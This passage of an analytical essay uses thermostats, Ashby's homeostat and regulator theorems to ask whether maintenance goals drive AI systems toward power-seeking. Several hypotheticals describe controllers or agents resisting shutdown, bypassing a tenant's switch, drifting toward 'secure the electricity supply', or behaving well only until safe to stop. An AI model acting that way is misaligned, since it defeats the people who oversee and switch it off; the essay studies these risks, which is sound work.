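Ashby's definition of trial and error shows how little the outer loop needs. The organism makes trials only while something is wrong, gives each one a limited time, and stops at the first that brings relief. Each new trial is no better than the one before, "but only different". The homeostat has no lookahead, so nothing about a setting can influence it until that setting is in effect. In The Santiago Boys' interview *Andy Pickering*, Pickering says that the homeostat contained no representations and interacted with the world without trying to understand it. Still, the setting it ends with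 fits its surroundings, as the glass fibre showed, and the good regulator theorem raises the question of whether such a fit amounts to a model.

### How long a blind search takes

Adapting without prediction can be extremely slow. Suppose, as Ashby did, that a system has N variables and that each has a chance p of becoming stable in any one second. If all of them must come right in the same second, the average wait is

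(1/p)^N seconds.

If the parts can become stable one after another, each staying stable while the next one searches, the wait is N/p. If they all search at the same time and independently, the wait is on the order of 1/p.

For a thousand variables and p = 1/2, the first wait is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. The second is 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes (the book prints 8 minutes, which doesn't fit the formula). In the third case, the slowest of the thousand variables takes about 11 seconds on average.

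A fully connected homeostat has the first kind of wait, because every magnet pushes on every other. This hardly mattered with one or two units, and the reversals described above took one to four steps. Trying all 390,625 combinations at one every two or three seconds would take nine to fourteen days. A homeostat with as many parts as a brain would never finish, and Ashby spent much of the rest of the book on systems whose parts can adapt separately.

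The homeostat also keeps no record of what worked. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, and Ashby restores the first, it has to start its search again. A single setting can sometimes suit both. When he repeatedly reversed one connection, the second setting that came up was stable either way, so the machine kept it. But if one setting in ten suits any given environment, only one in 10^N suits all N of them. If finding a setting for one environment takes a second, finding one that suits three takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

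### Blind trial with more powerful actions

The homeostat can change its own behaviour to serve an unending goal, yet it does not seek power. Its outer loop does nothing until a magnet is already well off centre, so the prospect of a disturbance next week has no effect on it. This matters because someone who argues that maintenance goals lead to power-seeking could dismiss the thermostat, whose response is fixed, and say that the danger begins when a system can change its own behaviour.

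However, the homeostat might be harmless only because all it can do is turn magnets. The following example of a stronger version is based on reasoning from the mechanism, not on an experiment. Suppose a homeostat controls the heating of a room, and its switches connect it to other equipment in the building as well as to the heater. The tenant turns the heater off at the wall but leaves the controller running. The room cools, so the homeostat's switches step through settings until one happens to bypass the wall switch. The room warms up, the error stops, and the machine keeps that setting. The next time the tenant tries to turn the heater off, it stays on. This would look like deliberate resistance, but the machine has no information about the tenant and would have arrived at the same setting if the wall switch had broken.

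Ashby explains an experiment with rats in much the same way. The psychologist Mowrer put rats in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that cut off the current. A rat would jump, squeal and bite at the grill until it happened to press the pedal, and after about ten trials it usually went straight to it. Pressing the pedal removed the source of the disturbance. If the source is a person, trial and error can settle on an action against that person, because it selects actions only by whether they stop the disturbance.

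The search can also do damage before it succeeds. Ashby imagined a homeostat with a powerful spring that would drag the magnets off centre if they ever passed through one particular position. The machine would do nothing to avoid that position, and would "blindly evoke the 'lethal' action". If each trial has a chance p of ending the search safely and a chance q of disaster, the chance that disaster comes first is

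q/(p + q).

If, for illustration, one setting in ten is safe and one in a hundred is disastrous, each search has a 9% chance of reaching a disastrous setting before a safe one. Every new disturbance that upsets the current setting starts another search, and over ten searches the risk of disaster reaches 61%. In the 1948 article that introduced the homeostat, which Pickering quotes, Ashby wrote about far more capable synthetic brains and suggested that the simplest way to find out how it would all end was "to make the thing and see". That is reasonable advice for a device made of four magnets, but not for a machine whose trials can do permanent harm.

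Blind trial is much less likely to find an elaborate scheme. Suppose that taking control of the building's electricity requires twenty moves, that a blind trial has a one in ten chance of finding each, and that the room gets no warmer until all twenty are in place. The search would need about 10²⁰ trials. If each move made the room a little warmer and stayed in place while the search continued, about 200 would be enough. So blind trial could build up a large store of resources only if the steps towards it helped to warm the room along the way.

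Shutting down the controller is different from shutting down the heater. If the tenant unplugs the controller, the relay has no current and the switches cannot step, so they are in the same positions when the tenant plugs it back in. The machine changes a setting only when an error reaches it while it is running and another trial can follow. A shutdown that ends the trial meets neither condition, so a single homeostat could not learn to avoid being shut down, however often it happened.

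Many homeostats could drift toward being hard to unplug without any of them learning anything. Ashby compared his principle to natural selection, since unstable arrangements destroy themselves and stable ones take their place. Suppose a thousand controllers are running and a few have reached, by chance, settings that block access to the plug. Over the years people unplug most of the others, and those few remain. If an engineer then copies the settings of the longest-running units into new ones, the next thousand will be hard to unplug.

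### Two loops for AI agents

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of Ashby's two loops for AI agents, meaning language models that use tools over thousands of steps. The proposal is part of a programme called agent cybernetics, which also borrows Ashby's law of requisite variety. The two loops are meant to deal with goal drift, in which the original instruction has less and less influence on what an agent does as its working text fills up with error messages and half-finished sub-tasks. In one example, an agent that is supposed to study the theoretical limits of language models' reasoning drifts towards benchmarks for prompt-writing.

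The inner loop keeps the agent on its current goal by putting the instruction back into the working text, about every 20 to 50 steps for a coding agent, and by triggering new planning when the agent strays. The outer loop takes over when the inner loop keeps failing, for instance when the same requirements are still broken after several consecutive checks. It can reformulate the goal, split it into new sub-goals or refer it to a human overseer. Wang and colleagues say that this kind of goal revision "remains largely unimplemented" in current systems.

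They credit the scheme to Ashby and read his outer loop as redrawing the limits within which the variables must stay. In *Design for a Brain*, however, the species fixes the limits on the essential variables, and the outer loop changes only the connections that keep the variables inside them. On the night at −30 °C, a homeostat would step through its settings until morning, since none of them could get more than full power out of the heater. The newer kind of outer loop could lower the target to 10 °C, which the heater can hold, or ask the tenant what to do. Either would be safer than searching for more heat. But an agent free to rewrite a goal that keeps failing could also replace "keep the room at 20 °C" with "secure the electricity supply". Wang and colleagues warn that confusing routine upkeep of a goal with revision of it can lead to "uncontrolled objective drift", and for research agents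 they ask for evidence and explicit confirmation before a new question replaces the old one.

Their design also gives the agent a *world model*, an internal representation it can use to predict the results of different actions. The outer loop uses this model to simulate a revised goal before adopting it. This would greatly improve on blind trial, because an agent could rule out an action like releasing Ashby's spring without trying it. It would also remove the obstacle that kept the homeostat from learning about shutdown. A simulated shutdown does not end the trial, so an agent with a good enough world model could compare a future in which somebody turns it off with one in which nobody does.

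## Whether a regulator must contain a model of its world

If thermostats had world models, much of the contrast between a thermostat and a planner would disappear. A theorem in cybernetics seems to imply that they do. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that regulating anything well requires building a model of it.

The question is difficult partly because "model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using "world model" to mean predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators alike. Some of the theorems about regulators use much weaker senses than any of these, and a thermostat has a model in some of those weaker senses.

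### An output that depends on the weather

Conant and Ashby's theorem is about three variables. S is the state of the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome that the two produce together. A regulator is optimal if it makes the *entropy* of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

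Suppose that the outdoor temperature T_out is −10, 0 or 10 °C with equal probability, and that the regulator holds the heater at a steady setting u of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The room from the earlier examples settles at T_out + 40u. If the regulator sets the heater to 0.75 at −10 °C, 0.5 at 0 °C and 0.25 at 10 °C, the room always settles at 20 °C, so the entropy of the room temperature is zero. If the setting at 0 °C is instead 0.5 or 0.75 at random, with equal probability, the room settles at 20 °C five times in six and at 30 °C one time in six, and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

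The proof generalises this. Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between outputs that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity. Without it, each state of the system has exactly one output:

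R = h(S).

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator's output is a function, h, of the system's state. They call the regulator a model because of this function. They concluded that model-making had gone "from optional to compulsory", and that the brain must work by forming models of its environment.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, replies that Conant and Ashby's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. The proof gives the regulator the system's state as input, so a device that passes its input on unchanged would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the function from the system's state to the regulator's can be a constant. In a cellar whose temperature does not depend on the weather, the best regulator would leave the heater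 at the same setting all year, and that setting would count as a model of the weather.

An ordinary thermostat hardly falls under the theorem, because it isn't optimal and its output isn't a function of the temperature. It lets the room drift between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, and at 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which edge of the dead band the room reached last. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the error has to happen before the regulator can respond. They compared it with a cow in a cold wind. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when its blood cools, but the skin senses the wind first and triggers the same response, so the blood in the brain warms up. A thermostat has an equivalent of the brain centre but not of the skin.

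### Remembering enough for many tasks

Wentworth also worked out when a regulator really must store a model. In his version, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator receives some data and keeps a summary of it, then receives further data that determine which task it faces, and then acts on the summary and the later data alone. He proves that the summary must contain the regulator's full probability distribution over the states of the system if four conditions hold:

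- The regulator has to make the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- Information arrives at more than one time, so the regulator must keep some of it until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so the summary is as small as it can be without making the decisions worse.
- The later data can select among many tasks. For any two different distributions, there is at least one task on which the best action differs.

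For example, suppose the evening's barometer reading puts the chance of frost at 10%, 50% or 90%. If the regulator only has to decide whether to leave the heating on overnight, which is worth doing when the chance of frost is above 40%, a memory with two values is enough. If it might also have to decide whether to drain the pipes, which is worth doing only above 80%, the memory must also distinguish 50% from 90%. With enough tasks of this kind, the memory has to contain the chance of frost itself.

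A thermostat makes rough decisions, remembers only whether the heater is on, and has one task. Wentworth's result therefore gives no reason to think it contains a model. The fourth condition is the most interesting for more capable systems, because having to be ready for many different tasks forces a regulator to store a model.

### Beliefs that an observer can read into a thermostat

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers thermostats. It defines a *good set* as all the combined states of the regulator and its surroundings that count as success. For a thermostat, this might be every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside.

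To work this through, let the thermostat have two states, heating and off, and let the room change by one degree at each step, up if the heater is on and down if it is off. The thermostat goes to "heating" when it measures 20 °C or less and to "off" when it measures 24 °C or more. If the heater is on at 25 °C, the next step takes the room to 26 °C, so that combination does not belong in a regulating set. Neither does "off" at 19 °C, since the room would fall to 18 °C. From every other combination the room stays within its limits indefinitely. The largest regulating set is therefore:

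- heating, with the room at 19 to 24 °C
- off, with the room at 20 to 25 °C.

An observer can now treat each state of the thermostat as a belief. "Heating" stands for the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 °C, and "off" for the belief that it is between 20 and 25 °C. These beliefs change like those of a person who reasons sensibly but forgets some of the evidence. Somebody who knows that the room is between 19 and 24 °C, and heats it for one step, can infer that it is now between 20 and 25 °C. If the thermometer then shows at least 24 °C, the room must be at 24 or 25 °C. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for the true but less precise belief that the room is between 20 and 25 °C.

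Virgo and colleagues prove that, for every successful regulator and any regulating set, an observer can attribute beliefs to the regulator that change consistently with its sensor readings and always imply that its goal is being met. They stress that these beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the device, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Choosing a different regulating set gives the same thermostat different beliefs. If the observer includes only the combinations in the thermostat's normal cycle, "heating" means 20 to 23 °C and "off" means 21 to 24 °C.

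The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and affect where the detective looks next. They think many systems lie in between, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model.

If the surroundings include a tenant who might unplug the heater for good, a regulating set can contain only situations in which the tenant never does so, because otherwise the room would eventually get too cold. Under the theorem, an observer who uses such a set will therefore attribute to the thermostat, in both of its states, the belief that nobody will ever unplug the heater. This belief is like the doorstop's in that no sensor reading can change it and it makes no difference to what the thermostat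 does.

### Reproducing the disturbance

Control engineers have a stricter result, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises it as the requirement that a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

A perfect controller must keep countering the weather after the error has fallen to zero. Because the error is its only input, it must then generate the right output by itself.

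An integral term can hold the heating steady when the weather is constant, because its running total does not change while the error is zero. An integrator "models" a constant disturbance d in the sense that d obeys the equation dd/dt = 0, and the integrator's output obeys the same equation when its input is zero.

It does less well if the weather keeps changing. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls steadily by 1 °C an hour. The controller with gains of 0.25 and 0.1 leaves the room a quarter of a degree too cold for as long as the fall continues. If the outdoor temperature instead swings 5 °C either side of its average over each day, the room swings about 0.3 °C either side of its set point. To remove that daily swing entirely, the controller needs a part that oscillates once every 24 hours, such as

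d²w/dt² = −(2π/24)² w + e.

A nonzero error changes the size and timing of the oscillation. Once the error is zero, w continues to rise and fall once a day. The controller can add w and its rate of change to its output, in suitable proportions, to cancel the daily cycle without measuring the outdoor temperature. But a designer has to build in the 24-hour period, so this oscillator would not cancel a disturbance from a neighbour's oven on a 5-hour cycle.

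The running total in a PID controller is a model of the weather only in a limited sense, because it reflects how much output the controller must supply, whatever the cause. If the total is 7.5 degree-hours when the room temperature is steady, one can work out that it is −10 °C outside, but only if everything else is normal. If the heater has lost a third of its power, the total will also be 7.5 when it is 0 °C outside.

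An on-off thermostat does not have even this much. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain that the principle assumes, among other things, that a controller stops responding to the system once the system is in a target state. They point out that a controller using error feedback violates this assumption if there is noise and the target includes some margin. An on-off thermostat likewise keeps the room within a band only by continuing to react to it. Its heater is on for the fraction of the time the weather requires, but the thermostat doesn't store that fraction.

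Even where the principle applies, its scope is limited. Ruffini notes that the classical version is for linear systems and that nonlinear ones need further assumptions. Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to justify one of the standard assumptions, that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. They also show that an observer can interpret a controller of this kind as having beliefs about the disturbance, but these beliefs change on a fixed schedule and not really in response to new observations.

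### How much regulation a bit of information allows

The results so far concern regulators that are optimal or that succeed for ever. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a bound that also covers mediocre ones. Write X for the state of the system before the controller acts and C for the state of the controller. The *mutual information* I(X;C) is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. If ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves, then

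ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any controller could achieve with the same actions and no sensor. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of regulation.

Suppose the room's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and +4 °C, and the controller can only shift the temperature up or down by a chosen amount. Without a sensor, shifting the temperature does not narrow the range, so ΔH_open is zero. A sensor that places the temperature in one of eight one-degree intervals supplies 3 bits of information, which lets the controller bring the room to within half a degree of its set point. This shrinks the range from 8 °C to 1 °C and reduces the entropy by log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the most this sensor allows.

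A controller can remove less uncertainty than its sensor's information allows. If a sensor's noise is as large as the variation in temperature, each reading supplies half a bit of information (for normally distributed errors). A controller that corrects by the full reading achieves nothing, because it replaces the room's variation with the sensor's noise. Touchette and Lloyd show that reducing the gain fixes this. Here, correcting by half the reading reduces uncertainty about the temperature by the full half bit.

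The term ΔH_open matters because some actions reduce uncertainty without any information. On a day at 0 °C, a heater fixed at half power will eventually bring the room to 20 °C from any starting temperature. A steady temperature therefore doesn't show that a regulator is sensing anything.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. Suppose mornings are equally likely to be freezing or mild, and the room is comfortable only if the heater is on when it is freezing and off when it is mild. A regulator could remove all uncertainty about comfort by running an air conditioner at full power every morning, so that the room is never comfortable. This makes ΔH_open one bit, and the bound then allows a regulator that always keeps the room comfortable to have no information about the weather, which is impossible.

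A 2026 extension of the bound deals with this by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the outcomes are from a goal, and comparing the regulator with the best one that lacks its information. The regulator's advantage cannot exceed the information it has, apart from a correction term that is zero if it meets the goal exactly. A regulator that is right every morning therefore needs at least one bit, and one that is right on 99% of mornings needs about 0.92 bits.

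Ruffini's version needs no probabilities for the disturbances. He compares how far a computer could compress the record of what happens with the regulator on and with it off. If the compressed record is 100 bits shorter with the regulator on, the regulator and its world probably share about 100 bits of structure. An explanation in which they share less is roughly half as likely for each bit below 100.

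These results show that good regulation requires a certain amount of information, but a regulator can have that information without making any predictions. The 3 bits in the example above are about the current temperature and don't include what would happen if the controller did something else.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A regulator's fixed response carries some information about how the world works. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a world with n states and an agent with m actions. They prove that an observer who starts with no idea how the actions change the states gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about those effects by learning which action is optimal in each state. For a room that can be cold, comfortable or hot, and a heater that can be on or off, that is 3 bits. Fully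 describing how each action changes each state would take twelve independent probabilities. Even an optimal thermostat would therefore reflect only a small part of what an engineer needs to know to predict the room.

An agent that can pursue many goals must contain far more. Richens and colleagues consider agents that receive a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals (such as reaching one state, taking a particular action there, and then reaching another) or a choice between several sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They prove that anyone who can check what the agent would do for different goals can recover a predictive model from its answers. If P is the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, the error in the recovered value is at most

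√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a faulty heater lights on 70% of attempts. The agent will make ten attempts, and it succeeds if it correctly predicts whether the heater will light at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent picks whichever result is more likely, so it picks "more than r" when r is 6 or lower and "at most r" when r is 7 or higher. From the point where it switches, an observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without asking the agent for a probability.

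For this heater and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.22 for goals with 11 steps and 0.07 for goals with 101. If the goals are long, even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model. When its success rate on goals with 1,001 steps is only a tenth of the best possible, the maximum error is still below 0.07.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything, that act partly at random, or that are less general.

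A thermostat has only one goal, so it is very different from this kind of agent. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal without containing a predictive model. It can take the better of two actions even though nothing in it determines how likely either is to work.

The theorem is also less alarming for upkeep than its title suggests. It covers goals about what happens now, next or eventually, but none about what must always be true, so it does not imply that a system that only maintains a condition has a model. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a world in which somebody can shut the agent down permanently. Finally, its error bound permits large relative errors about rare events. If there is a 0.1% chance that someone unplugs the heater in a given hour, an agent with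 δ = 0.1 on goals with 101 steps could treat that chance as zero and stay well within the bound.

A world model, then is hard to avoid when a system is general. Keeping a room at 20 °C does not require one, even for a century. But a system that controls the heating and can also book flights, repair software and negotiate with suppliers probably has a predictive model, whether or not the heating needs one. The imaginary AI in the flat is an example, since it understands more than its instruction requires.

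### Three grades of model

These results use "model" for at least three different things, which give a system very different abilities.

| Grade | What the system contains | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A state that varies with the state of its surroundings | The switch in an on-off thermostat | Responding to a room that is cold now |
| Disturbance pattern | A part that changes in the same way as a disturbance | An integral term, or a 24-hour oscillator | Cancelling weather that follows the pattern |
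| What-if model | Predictions of what would follow from different actions | The agents that Richens and colleagues describe | Comparing actions before taking any of them |

The homeostat belongs in the first row, because its final setting fits its surroundings but contains no prediction of what other settings would do.

A controller that adapts to a regular disturbance can appear to foresee it. If a tenant airs the room every night at eleven, a controller with a 24-hour oscillator will learn to add heat beforehand. It has only matched a rhythm to past errors, and it has no means of comparing extra heat with, say, locking the window.

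The argument for power-seeking applies only to a system with a what-if model. Its fourth step requires the system to prevent a shutdown before anyone reaches for the plug, so the system has to compare a future in which someone pulls the plug with one in which nobody can. Neither of the first two grades allows that comparison. A homeostat without a what-if model can come to bypass a wall switch, but only after someone has used the switch.

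A what-if model is not enough either, because what the model covers also matters. A controller might use the equation for the heated room to predict the temperature under different heater settings. It could then predict the effect of two hours at full power, but not what would happen if the tenant unplugged the controller, since the equation has no term for the tenant or the plug. The system must also use its model to decide what to do, and Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove only that the model is there.

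## Whether a thermostat has a goal at all

Someone who believes that unending goals lead to power-seeking can reject the thermostat as a counterexample by denying that it has a goal. On this view, saying that a thermostat "wants" 20 °C is a figure of speech, like saying that water wants to run downhill, so the thermostat is not evidence about systems that do have goals.

If a thermostat has a maintenance goal, it is a counterexample showing that such a goal is not dangerous by itself. If it has no goal, then having one must take more than keeping a condition true for decades, because a thermostat does that. The danger would then depend on whatever else a goal requires, and anyone who objects that a thermostat has no goal still has to say what that is.

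Crawford (2023) accepts that the thermostat has a goal, since he counts a system as goal-seeking if it can act to bring about a target state of the world. He argues that only extreme pressure to optimise would make such a system seek power. An objector could define "goal" so that only systems that plan have one. That definition is reasonable, but planning would then explain much of what the argument had attributed to the goal having no end.

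A third possibility is that having a goal is a matter of degree. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* answers the objection that thermostats can't have goals by arguing that real goals must have evolved from some minimal version. It proposes simple homeostatic circuits as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. A thermostat may then have too little of a goal to be dangerous, but anyone who argues this must still say what a dangerous system has more of. *Mind Everywhere* follows William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach a goal by different means. The homeostat had that ability, yet it did no more than a thermostat to avoid being unplugged. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) measures agency by the number and depth of the nested structures inside the agent, which also gives no obvious reason to expect resistance to shutdown.

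### Purpose as feedback

According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea that a machine with feedback has a purpose grew out of Norbert Wiener's wartime work with Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a "final condition" in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its orderly running is not directed to any final condition.

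"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then narrows the definition, calling behaviour *teleological* if the remaining error controls what the object does next. This definition requires no cause in the future. It also fits the thermostat, although the paper never mentions one. Only the phrase "final condition" is awkward, since it suits a torpedo that hits its target once better than a heater that must keep bringing a room back to 20 °C all winter.

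Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish purpose from prediction. An amoeba follows a moving source without anticipating where it will go, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what they call second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Under this scheme, a thermostat has a purpose but predicts nothing. "It predicts" is also too loose a description of the danger, since a cat can predict the mouse's path without predicting that somebody is about to shut the door.

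### Beliefs about the room and nothing else

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, went further and ascribed beliefs to the thermostat, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. In his account, the thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is that the room should be OK. He thinks the ascription is legitimate because the beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. He also prefers to ascribe the fewest beliefs that account for what a machine does, so he ascribes none to a stone. He concedes, however, that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs or goals to it.

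The beliefs that McCarthy does not ascribe to a thermostat matter more here. They include beliefs about the weather, and even about whether the heat is on. He gives an example from his own house, where it was once too hot upstairs. He wondered which of the two thermostats had a mistaken belief, but neither did. A valve had stuck, so the hot water kept flowing after the controller had commanded it to stop. The controller had no information that its command had failed, so it could not report the failure or work around it. McCarthy wanted a better system that could do both.

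McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace someone has cut. He would still say that it knows the room is too cold, because describing it that way helps with the repair. On his account, a disconnected thermostat has a goal and a true belief that the goal is not being met, but no belief about the disconnection. His improved controller would detect that its commands were having no effect. That would be useful when a valve sticks, but a controller would also need this information to start working around a tenant who had turned off the heating.

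### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer can calculate its behaviour from its physics, assume that it will work as its designer intended, or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett calls the third way the *intentional stance*, and holds that any system whose behaviour an observer can reliably and extensively predict with it really does have beliefs and desires.

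Dennett does not count a lectern as having beliefs and goals, even though it behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, because treating it as an agent (the intentional stance) predicts nothing that people did not already know. A thermostat barely qualifies, as a "degenerate" case. Its supposed beliefs are hardly even about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects that much of Dennett's writing sounds as if an observer needs no justification for taking this stance, which lets thermostats qualify too easily.

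Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses and buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. A device with so many connections to its surroundings would no longer work as the controller of a train, and Dennett uses this to show how its internal states come to be about this particular room. But more senses and more actions are also among the changes that might make upkeep dangerous.

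His rule for attributing beliefs can be used to test the stance on shutdown. The rule is to credit a system with every truth that is relevant to its desires and that its experience has made available. An ordinary thermostat experiences only temperature, so the observer attributes no belief about the tenant to it and correctly predicts that it won't resist. Suppose the improved thermostat hears the tenant say that she will take it off the wall on Friday and leave the room unheated. The observer should now credit it with that belief and expect it to try to stop her if it can.

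A thermostat may not do everything a perfectly rational agent with the same goal would do. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and then revises that assumption downwards as the circumstances require. For example, a thermostat could have excellent hearing but use it only to detect complaints about the cold. To know how far to revise, the observer needs either a record of the system's behaviour in similar situations or some knowledge of how it works inside.

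### Stricter accounts of agency

Some philosophers and psychologists would not count the thermostat as an agent. Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, puts the capacity to form and commit to plans at the "ground floor" of agency, and a thermostat has no plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require a system's actions and goals to depend on its environment, its accessible history and a repertoire that adapts. A thermostat stores only whether the heater is on, and its repertoire is fixed. *Agency* (2024) defines agency as action aimed at goals that the agent selects, but a thermostat's goal is selected by the tenant.

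Shepherd also measures an agent's control over carrying out an intention by how often the agent would succeed across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. If Bill would hit the bullseye in 11 of 100 throws, his control over hitting it is 0.11. The same measure applies loosely to a heating controller that keeps the room warm on 97 nights out of 100 and fails on the three coldest. If an engineer adds 100 nights on which the tenant unplugs the heater, the controller's score falls to 97 out of 200, and it can get close to a perfect score only by stopping the tenant. So whether "more control" includes resisting shutdown depends on whether the engineer counts shutdown among the circumstances to overcome.

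The psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of agency comes closest to describing a thermostat, because it is built on feedback. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he describes agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how best to do so in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are effective. *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, emptywheel's commentary on his book, compares this organisation to a thermostat. But a basic thermostat doesn't fully meet the definition, because it makes no decision about how to warm the room and, as McCarthy's example of a stuck valve shows, may not even detect that its action failed.

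Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, distinguishes four types of agency: goal-directed in early vertebrates, intentional in early mammals, rational in early apes and shared in early humans. *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, by emptywheel, recounts how a lizard and a squirrel illustrate the first two. The lizard makes a series of go or no-go decisions to eat, freeze or run. The squirrel, when it spots a nut on a lower branch, can choose between jumping down to it and going back to take another way. The lizard counts as an agent, although it can escape a snake without comparing two futures. Even on this stricter account, a system can have a goal without making the kind of comparison that the power-seeking argument relies on.

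### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation. *Selection* means evaluating many options and keeping the best. A program that designs heating systems might score ten thousand layouts of pipes and radiators, and a bad layout wastes only computing time. *Control* means steering a single course of events as it happens. A heat-seeking missile has only one flight, and every turn changes what its later turns can achieve.

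Selection is easier to measure. If only ten of the ten thousand layouts are as good as the program's final choice, the program has hit a target that covers 0.1% of the options. A thermostat produces only one night's temperatures, so an observer has to decide what to compare them with. The thermostat looks impressive next to a heater that switches on at random, but much less impressive next to a heater that runs at half power on a night when half power is right.

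Demski places several systems along this line:

- A thermostat controls without any search.
- A guided missile also controls, but it can use a simple world model to track its target. It probably gets its course from a formula. For example, if a missile flies at 600 metres per second and its target crosses straight ahead at 200, it should aim about 19° in front of the target, because the sine of that angle is 200/600. The calculation yields one course and compares it with no other.
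- A chess program controls the game, since every move counts and it can't take one back. But it chooses each move by selection, evaluating a great many possible moves inside its model of the game.

The homeostat is harder to classify because it tries one setting after another, like a selection process, but does so on its actual magnets, so every bad trial has real effects. Demski classes a gambler who has to learn which slot machine pays best as a controller for the same reason, since each pull costs money as well as giving information.

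Demski was responding to a stricter definition that counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through options and scores them against an explicitly represented objective. That definition includes the chess program but excludes the thermostat, and also excludes the missile if the missile runs on formulas. Demski thinks that systems become "agent-like" at some point before they contain a search, and that a powerful controller without a search could still be badly misaligned with what people want. Such a controller would be less likely, though, to form an explicit plan to behave well only until it was safe to stop. Demski admits to being somewhat confused about the distinction, which may be more between two ways of analysing a system than between two kinds of system.

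### Deliberation and reaction

In *Deliberation Everywhere*, Sourbut defines a *deliberation* as a process that generates candidate proposals, promotes some over others, and turns the result into action. A *reaction* is the special case with exactly one proposal, so there is nothing to compare. Sourbut classes the thermostat's behavior as a reaction because it adjusts the heat without comparing alternatives.

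Reactions can be powerful. Gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, repeatedly computes one direction in which to change the network and changes it a little. Sourbut counts each step as a reaction. Natural selection is a deliberation, because it tries a huge number of variants at once and promotes the fitter ones. It uses far more resources than gradient descent to get comparable results, because most of those variants are useless, while gradient descent computes one good change at a time.

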